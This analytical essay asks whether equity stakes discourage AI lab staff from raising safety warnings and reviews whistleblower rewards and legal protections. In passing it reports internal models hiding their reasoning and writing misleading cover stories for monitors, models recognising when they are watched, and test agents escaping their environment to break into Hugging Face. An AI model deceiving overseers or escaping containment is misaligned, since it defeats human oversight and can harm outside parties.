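Far more people had already signed a milder request, "Pacing the Frontier", which staff at several AI companies published on 28 July. Willison (2026) reports that it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. A copy of the list made that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. The total later passed 1,300.

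Signing probably carried little risk at either company, because Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the signers were also asking for tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary, not for the slowdown itself. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 people, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously. Some may have worked for companies with less sympathetic leaders, and others may have wanted to avoid attention online.

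By October, a small group of elite researchers was openly opposing their employers' strategy and sometimes winning, Axios reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). Some OpenAI researchers had criticised a political group that campaigns for the AI industry, and Greg Brockman dropped a plan to give it another $25 million. Staff also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to supporting some of it, including an independent auditing bill in California. A company spokesperson said what OpenAI saw in its own technology ultimately decided its policies.

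Some of these researchers are among the best-paid scientists in the world, and the largest pay packages have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. This pay evidently didn't stop them from opposing things their employers wanted. Curi attributes their influence to their scarcity, which makes them hard to replace. They also have favourable vesting schedules, so they may have less unvested equity to lose.

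Famous researchers who warned in public while still holding shares are a poor guide to how other employees will act. They can argue openly with the chief executive because rival companies would quickly hire them and compensate them for any lost shares. A less famous colleague with $4 million in unvested shares can't count on the same offers.

An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. On this view, ignoring warnings could also hurt the share price by driving away the people the company depends on.

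### What the unnamed sources said

On 24 November, five days after Anthropic's listing, Mills (2026) reported on debates inside the two companies in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen people familiar with those debates said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some people wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

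The sources said the most advanced internal models had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning, or of writing a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Researchers also feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

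All of these sources were anonymous, and some worked outside the companies. The table compares what people said in 2026 under their own names with what they said anonymously.

| Statement or request | Who made it | Position of company leaders |
|---|---|---|
| AI could cause human extinction | Hubinger, Marks and Benton, by name | Anthropic's own prospectus warned of it |
| Governments should help develop tools for slowing AI | 867 named staff on the first day | Amodei and Pachocki signed too |
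| Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence | Hubinger, by name | Amodei called for slower development days later |
| Unreleased models hide their reasoning | Unnamed sources | Both companies promised caution in general terms |
| Companies should stop training new models | Unnamed sources | Amodei rejects a halt |

Staff gave their names mostly when they agreed with their leaders. OpenAI's Sam Altman had also said in July that the industry might have to pace AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Later in September, Hubinger quoted an essay by his chief executive when he wrote that development was becoming too fast to keep safe.

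This pattern fits the idea that equity mainly discourages warnings that could cost staff money, but it has other explanations. Confidentiality agreements normally cover test results and not opinions about the future, and they apply equally to people paid in cash. Fewer people may also want a halt, which would explain why fewer explicitly ask for one. The pattern has exceptions, such as Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who said publicly in September that models increasingly recognise when they are being watched, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). He was describing a technical weakness in how companies test models, though not a secret about a particular model.

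A named evaluator who publicly opposed a particular release while holding a large stake would be much stronger evidence against the claim. No one in the table did that. But an evaluator who talked managers out of a release would have no reason to go to the press, so such cases could be common without outsiders knowing.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The only safety staff known to have lost their jobs in this period worked with specific, confidential information. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. OpenAI dismissed both around the start of October, along with Jasmine Wang, a programme manager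 on its safety team.

OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The company later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

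The three gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said the company objected, only verbally, to how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believed OpenAI had put its near-term corporate interests ahead of safety.

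In a joint letter on 8 October, they denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information and denied any misconduct in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. They also wrote that OpenAI's handling of the matter was making current employees afraid to speak.

Outsiders can't tell which side is right. Companies have good reasons to control who sees sensitive information, and the three people could each have broken the rules in a different way. But if OpenAI had a strong case, a more specific explanation would have reassured the remaining staff more. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, concluded that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

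Neither Forlini nor Chan mentions what happened to the researchers' equity. On the usual terms, the researchers lost any unvested equity and should have kept the rest, though OpenAI could still exclude them from future tender offers. They published their letter only after losing their jobs, so there is no sign that any of them chose to risk their shares to warn the public.

Their colleagues' fears depend on what those colleagues believe about the case, whichever account is true. If the October dismissals raised the hypothetical engineer's estimate of her chance of dismissal from 30% to 40%, her expected loss from dismissal would rise from $1.2 million to $1.6 million.

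Hubinger, by contrast, was still Anthropic's head of alignment science in late November, more than two months after saying the company had no plan. The difference may reflect the two companies' cultures. It may also mean that staff can safely say humanity is in danger, but take a greater risk when they handle the details of a particular incident, even for an auditor their employer invited.

### Are the warnings advertising?

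Some critics think equity encourages warnings about risk. VandeHei and Allen report the charge that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour the biggest companies. An AI system that could end humanity would have to be extremely capable, and investors pay for capability. If the critics are right, someone with $10 million in shares would gain by predicting extinction, and Hubinger's statement would be weak evidence that staff speak against their own interests.

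Coxon, who no longer had Anthropic shares to promote, denied that the fear was a marketing stunt. He said executives and senior researchers expressed fear in private but softened their language in the press, whereas advertisers would sound more afraid in public than in private. VandeHei and Allen support his account, saying that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly worried over months of conversations. But people talking to reporters know that their words may reach the public, so these conversations are only partly private.

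The argument also works better for some warnings than for others. A warning that AI will soon be powerful enough to kill everyone might impress an investor, but a warning that your own company doesn't know how to control it suggests delays, lawsuits and new laws. Lichtenberg reports that within about two days of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. A licensing law might protect the largest companies from smaller rivals, but a pause seems unlikely to make them more valuable.

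After the November report about unreleased models, the investment site 24/7 Wall St. warned in *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026) that models held back for safety bring in no revenue.

The accusation that these warnings are advertising and the worry that shares keep staff silent can both be right. A stake might encourage staff to talk about how powerful AI will become, but discourage them from reporting a fault that would keep this year's model off the market. The public would then hear many general warnings and few specific ones, much as in the table above. The security experts interviewed in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) based their case for tighter oversight on incidents already on record, which outsiders can investigate without guessing anyone's motives.

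### What happened to the prices

If warnings of extinction advertise AI companies, valuations should rise after them. Anthropic had no public share price in September, so the only evidence in its case is indirect. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. When Hubinger spoke, press reports suggested that the listing could value it at close to $2 trillion, and it eventually listed at about $1.5 trillion, counting options and other promised shares. Other events in those months could explain both the rise since May, which would support the advertising theory, and the shortfall from $2 trillion, which would count against it.

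Mills's report of 24 November appeared before the stock market opened. Anthropic's shares closed that day at $81.91, about 7% below the previous Friday's close. The drop is some evidence against the advertising theory, but the shares had been falling since their first day, and commentators mostly gave other reasons for it.

The next event is a better test of whether safety measures cost shareholders money. On Monday 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The company was also moving more than 100 people from model-building teams to safety and security work. The shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

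That rise would have added about $3 million to the average employee's stake. It also contradicts the assumption, behind many of the calculations in earlier sections, that a delay lowers the share price. The recently hired evaluator with $8 million in shares, who stood to lose $200,000 on average by giving an unfavourable verdict, would instead gain $280,000 if a delay added 7% to the price.

He would be unwise to count on it. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which may have excited investors more than the delay did. Amodei presented the delay as a precaution rather than a response to an incident. Investors might react quite differently if a company delayed a finished model because an evaluator had found it dangerous.

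The gain may not have lasted either. The shares closed at about $82.80 on Thursday 3 December, only 1% above their level on 24 November, then rose 11% the next day. With swings this large, a few days' trading can't show whether warnings raise or lower the value of anyone's shares.

Amodei's announcement also can't be used to test the forecast that Anthropic's staff would revolt if their leaders knowingly cut the value of the shares, because the shares went up. He still rejects the most expensive option, which is to stop or pause AI development. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he called this "infeasible and undesirable" in the same essay, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He also proposed laws providing for independent evaluators with the same access as employees.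 If those evaluators owned no shares, they would give the public a second opinion based on the same results the staff had seen.

### Does cash free people to speak?

If cash makes dismissal less frightening, staff who have sold shares should speak more freely. Some past departures fit this. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) notes that researchers who had earlier resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work, presumably once their stock had vested. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a founder of modern AI research, left Google in 2023 to talk about the risks. But people with long careers also have reputations that make reporters listen, and Hinton would probably have found an audience without any savings.

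The July petition fits less well with the idea that having cash is the main thing that frees staff to speak. Anthropic staff supplied 533 of the first signatures and OpenAI staff 330, even though many at OpenAI had cash from the October 2025 share sale and many at Anthropic had declined to sell a few months later. The companies differ in size, and Anthropic has always recruited people who worry about AI, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of cash, but it suggests that what people believed when they joined mattered more.

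Anthropic's listing will provide a larger test. The Information published Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the day the shares began trading, when most staff could not yet sell much. If they are waiting for cash before they leave, departures should increase in early 2027, when the company lets them sell a further 35% of their shares.

A wave of departures would be hard to interpret, since people with $10 million also leave to retire, start companies or have children. It could leave Anthropic with fewer critics if its most worried employees left quietly and stopped arguing with their managers. There would be clearer evidence that cash affects speech if employees who stayed became more willing, after selling shares, to put their names to the kind of specific concern that sources gave Mills anonymously. Staff who joined early enough to have vested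 most of their equity are the most worth watching, because they will have the most cash and the least to lose from dismissal.

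## Rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers as a counterweight

Governments can offset an employee's financial reasons for silence by paying people who report wrongdoing, or by making employers compensate staff they punish for speaking up. American law does both for financial fraud, but offers much less to someone who reports a dangerous AI model when no law has been broken.

### How the SEC's awards work

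The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, runs a whistleblower award programme that Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. To qualify, a person must voluntarily give the SEC original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with penalties of more than $1 million (SEC, 2020). The award is 10% to 30% of the money collected. For a $100 million penalty, the whistleblower receives $10 million to $30 million if the company pays in full, but $4 million to $12 million if the SEC collects only $40 million.

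Whistleblowers act "voluntarily" if they provide the information before the SEC, Congress or another regulator asks for it, according to the law firm BCLP's *Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Program*. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *What Violations Qualify for an SEC Whistleblower Award?* explains that the information can't come entirely from public sources such as news articles. The whistleblower need not work for the company. People whose main job is compliance or internal audit face extra restrictions, and often have to report internally and wait 120 days first. It is unclear whether a risk evaluator at an AI company would count as one of them.

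Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *SEC Whistleblower Program* reports that two whistleblowers shared about $98 million in a single case in 2024, with $82 million going to the one whose tip opened the investigation. The firm represents whistleblowers, so it has reason to advertise the largest awards.

### Do rewards bring more employees forward?

The best-known evidence predates the SEC's programme. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They drew these from 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, excluding cases that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. They read about 800 news articles per case to work out who first brought the fraud to light.

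Managers or directors revealed 64 of the 216 frauds. Employees revealed 17% of the other 152, more than any other group, while auditors revealed about 10% and the SEC 7%.

The False Claims Act gives people who bring qui tam suits over fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues looked at these suits to see whether money made a difference to whistleblowing. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where they are more likely to be able to bring such a suit, compared with 14% in other industries.

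Healthcare differs from other industries in more than its rewards, but the gap remained after the researchers allowed for whether an industry was regulated and how many layers of management its companies had. The small sample is a bigger weakness, because the percentages imply only about 20 healthcare frauds. The gap would have been much smaller if three or four employees had kept quiet.

Legal protection without a reward seemed to have less effect. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened protection for employees who report fraud at listed companies, but the share of frauds that employees revealed later fell from 18% to 13%. Auditors' share meanwhile rose from 6% to 24%, so employees' share could have fallen even if just as many employees were willing to speak. The studies of unemployment benefits and workplace safety are better evidence on fear of dismissal, and they suggest that protection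 helps.

Whistleblowers had good reason to fear retaliation. Among the employees whose names became public, 82% said their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Three whistleblowers received rewards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million under the False Claims Act, but such cases could take ten years.

### An award beside a stake

The average Anthropic employee held about $44 million in shares at the listing price, more than the largest possible award from a $100 million penalty. A $44 million award would require the SEC to collect about $147 million at the highest award rate, or $440 million at the lowest.

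That comparison makes awards look weaker than they are, because an employee who reports fraud doesn't lose their whole stake. The table shows how likely a $20 million award would have to be to cover the expected losses from dismissal and a lower share price, assuming a 30% chance of dismissal. The invented engineer has $4 million unvested, and half of the average holder's shares are unvested.

| Fall in the share price after the report | Engineer with $14 million | Average holder with $44 million |
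|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 8% | 38% |
| 20% | 19% | 70% |

Bowen and colleagues found the smaller fall, on average, after public accusations of financial misconduct. Dyck and colleagues found roughly the larger fall in the two days around when a fraud was revealed. Their figure is probably too high for a typical report, because they drew their cases from shareholder lawsuits, which tend to follow sharp falls.

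An award could be a serious counterweight for the engineer if she had good evidence of fraud, but it would often be too small for someone with $44 million, especially since the money might take years to arrive. Neither would receive anything for reporting a danger the company had not lied about, because there would be no penalty to share.

An award might also affect what employees believe. Someone who could earn $20 million by proving a fraud has less reason to explain away a suspicious document. But this too applies only to lawbreaking. For a risk evaluator deciding whether a strange test result matters, the shares would still be the only financial incentive.

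### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic must now publish regular financial reports and tell investors about the main risks to its business. Under American law, a listed company must not mislead investors, but it doesn't have to announce every important fact immediately. An employee could report a false statement about a safety test as a possible securities violation. An evaluator who thought one model was dangerous would have a much harder case if the company had said only that advanced AI might be catastrophic.

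(The rules against misleading investors also apply to private companies that sell shares, so OpenAI's staff can already seek SEC awards. Listing adds regular public statements that an employee can check against what they know.)

According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, employees of listed companies may also have protection under Sarbanes-Oxley if they report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules. The protection covers reports to a supervisor, but OpenAI's staff generally won't have it until the company is listed. The Dodd-Frank Act offers double back pay, but since a 2018 Supreme Court ruling it has protected only people who have reported to the SEC. An Anthropic evaluator who tells only her manager about a misleading statement would therefore have to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley.

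Under insider-trading law, staff who know of a serious undisclosed fault can't sell their own shares or bet that the price will fall. They also can't pass the information to someone else to trade on in return for a personal benefit, which lawyers call tipping. Reporting the fault to the SEC is not tipping.

Insiders who know bad news about a company can be tempted to trade on it, and a legal award for reporting it gives them a better option. Dyck and colleagues describe Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, who bet against its shares until he realised he was breaking insider-trading rules. He also gave information to a professional short seller, who paid him nothing, and offered it to a newspaper, which refused to pay. A lawyer who sued companies on behalf of shareholders gave him a small consulting contract.

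### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for better protection. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*, they objected that ordinary whistleblower laws "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. All the current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously.

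LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls California's general whistleblower law the most important existing protection for staff at the leading AI companies, but notes that it doesn't cover serious risks to public safety that violate no law.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a federal bill that three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced in 2025, would close much of that gap. It would protect employees who report any "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Employees would need only a reasonable belief that such a failure had occurred, and could report it to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or a manager with authority to act.

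Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want to remove its wording about an appropriate response. They fear that an employer could cite almost any response, however cosmetic, to argue that the employee had no protection. They also note that the bill leaves out researchers at independent evaluation organisations, because AI companies don't employ or pay them directly.

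The bill also limits whom an employee can tell. It would probably not have protected Tomek Korbak's conversations with the outside evaluator METR, which is neither a regulator nor part of OpenAI. It also would not protect a social media post like Evan Hubinger's.

As of December 2026, the whistleblower bill has not become law. In June, two of its sponsors proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave them their best chance of a vote, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). A broader draft law, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower section. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven other AI bills left committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. By mid-October, the House and a Senate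 committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Unless Congress enacts the whistleblower bill in some form before the new Congress begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some dangers that break no law. The danger must be catastrophic, which Sayidali and colleagues summarise as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law now protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. That includes risk evaluators, whose silence matters most, but not the invented engineer.

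SB 53 helps other employees indirectly. It requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety plan, so ignoring the plan is now illegal, and any employee can report the violation under California's general whistleblower law. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* still argues that the federal bill is better, because the bill covers more people and more kinds of disclosure.

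An EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, including, since August 2026, breaches of the EU's AI Act. It generally does not cover reports of dangers that involve no breach. But the Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a grave danger may itself be a breach. Unlike SB 53 and the federal bill, the directive also protects some people who go public about an imminent danger.

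The EU's AI Office runs a reporting channel for AI whistleblowers, the first of its kind, according to Gitau and colleagues. An engineer in San Francisco could use it, but European law might not protect her job.

| | Covers dangers that break no law? | Treatment of lost shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank | No | Compensation for retaliation, but courts may disagree about unvested shares |
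| Federal AI bill (not yet law) | Yes, if substantial and specific | Double back pay and damages, with no mention of shares |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if catastrophic, for risk staff only | Forbids retaliation, with no specific compensation for shares |
| EU directive and AI Act | Generally no | Compensation under national law, with no specific rule for shares |

### What a court might pay for lost shares

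The federal bill would give a wrongly dismissed employee their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and damages. Whether "pay" includes unvested shares could matter more than anything else in the bill. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably lets employees recover these shares, but they describe the case law as thin and contested. A California court recently held in *Shah v. Skillz* that stock options are not wages.

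Suppose the engineer earns a salary of $300,000, her $4 million in unvested shares would have vested over the next two years, and her case takes two years to win. She has lost $4.6 million. Double back pay on her salary alone comes to $1.2 million, about a quarter of her loss. If the court counts the shares as pay, she receives $9.2 million. (She might recover the shares as damages instead, but she couldn't count on that when deciding whether to speak.)

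The court would also have to choose a date for valuing the shares, and that choice could change the result a lot when the price swings as much as Anthropic's has.

Gitau and colleagues propose naming equity in the bill's definition of back pay. Sayidali and colleagues want the bill to treat taking back an employee's equity as illegal retaliation, which is what Daniel Kokotajlo feared when he left OpenAI. Both groups include the head of an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, so they are hardly neutral. But these changes would cost little for a company that doesn't retaliate.

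Neither change would help an employee whose warning lowers the share price. The recently hired evaluator with $8 million in shares had an expected loss of $200,000 because his verdict might delay a model. If the company listens to him and treats him well, no court will compensate him for that loss, because he has suffered no retaliation. Protection against dismissal therefore can't replace cash pay for evaluators.

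Many employees may not know their rights. According to Sayidali and colleagues, a federal audit office found in March 2026 that broad confidentiality agreements discourage reporting even when a company couldn't enforce them. The SEC has a rule against agreements that impede people from contacting it, and one company paid an $18 million penalty under that rule. The federal AI bill would stop a company from enforcing such an agreement against a whistleblower, but wouldn't punish it for making staff sign one.

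### The case against rewards

Critics argue that rewards attract false or exaggerated reports. An employee has little to lose by sending a weak tip to a regulator that might pay millions, and investigators could miss a good tip among the bad ones. But Dyck and colleagues found that, despite the rewards available in healthcare, a smaller proportion of shareholder suits were frivolous there than in other industries. They counted suits as frivolous if judges dismissed them or companies settled them for small sums, so the finding is only weak evidence about tips that never became lawsuits.

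Casey and Niblett argue in *Noise Reduction* that the design of a reward affects how many bad tips it attracts. Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower files a lawsuit, which takes time and usually a lawyer willing to risk unpaid work. Sending a tip to an agency is much easier. For AI, requiring a lawsuit might filter out too much, because an evaluator with a worrying but ambiguous result would struggle to find a lawyer to take the case.

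An award that rises with the penalty can also give people a reason to let a fraud grow before reporting it, although the SEC can reduce awards for unreasonable delay. With a dangerous model, even a short delay could be harmful. Employees who hold shares in a rival, or plan to join one, might have a reason besides the award to exaggerate the risk.

The prospect of a large award might lead staff to skip their managers and go straight to the regulator. AI companies have good reason to worry about this, because an evaluator's colleagues can often fix a fault in days, long before an agency could understand it. The SEC tries to limit this by giving credit for internal reports. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the information as if it had arrived on the date of the internal report. Using the company's own procedures can also increase the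 award.

Leaks are a bigger concern in AI cases than in most accounting fraud cases. Evidence that a model can help someone build a weapon might also help someone build one, and proof of a security flaw could help a thief steal the model. This is a good reason to pay only for reports to an agency that can keep them secret. It is a weaker reason to oppose all legal protection for whistleblowers, since employees with no safe official channel may go to the press instead.

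Rewards may also prevent wrongdoing before there is anything to report. Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes research by Heemin Lee finding that reward laws can help deter fraud. If so, counting awards and tips understates the value of these laws.

Extending the SEC's model to AI safety would require much larger fines. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, so a whistleblower awarded 30% would receive at most $300,000 per violation, a quarter of the engineer's expected loss from dismissal. If a company created a danger without breaking the law, there would be no fine to share. A government that wanted to reward people for reporting such a danger would have to pay them from public funds, and someone would have to decide whether the danger had been real.
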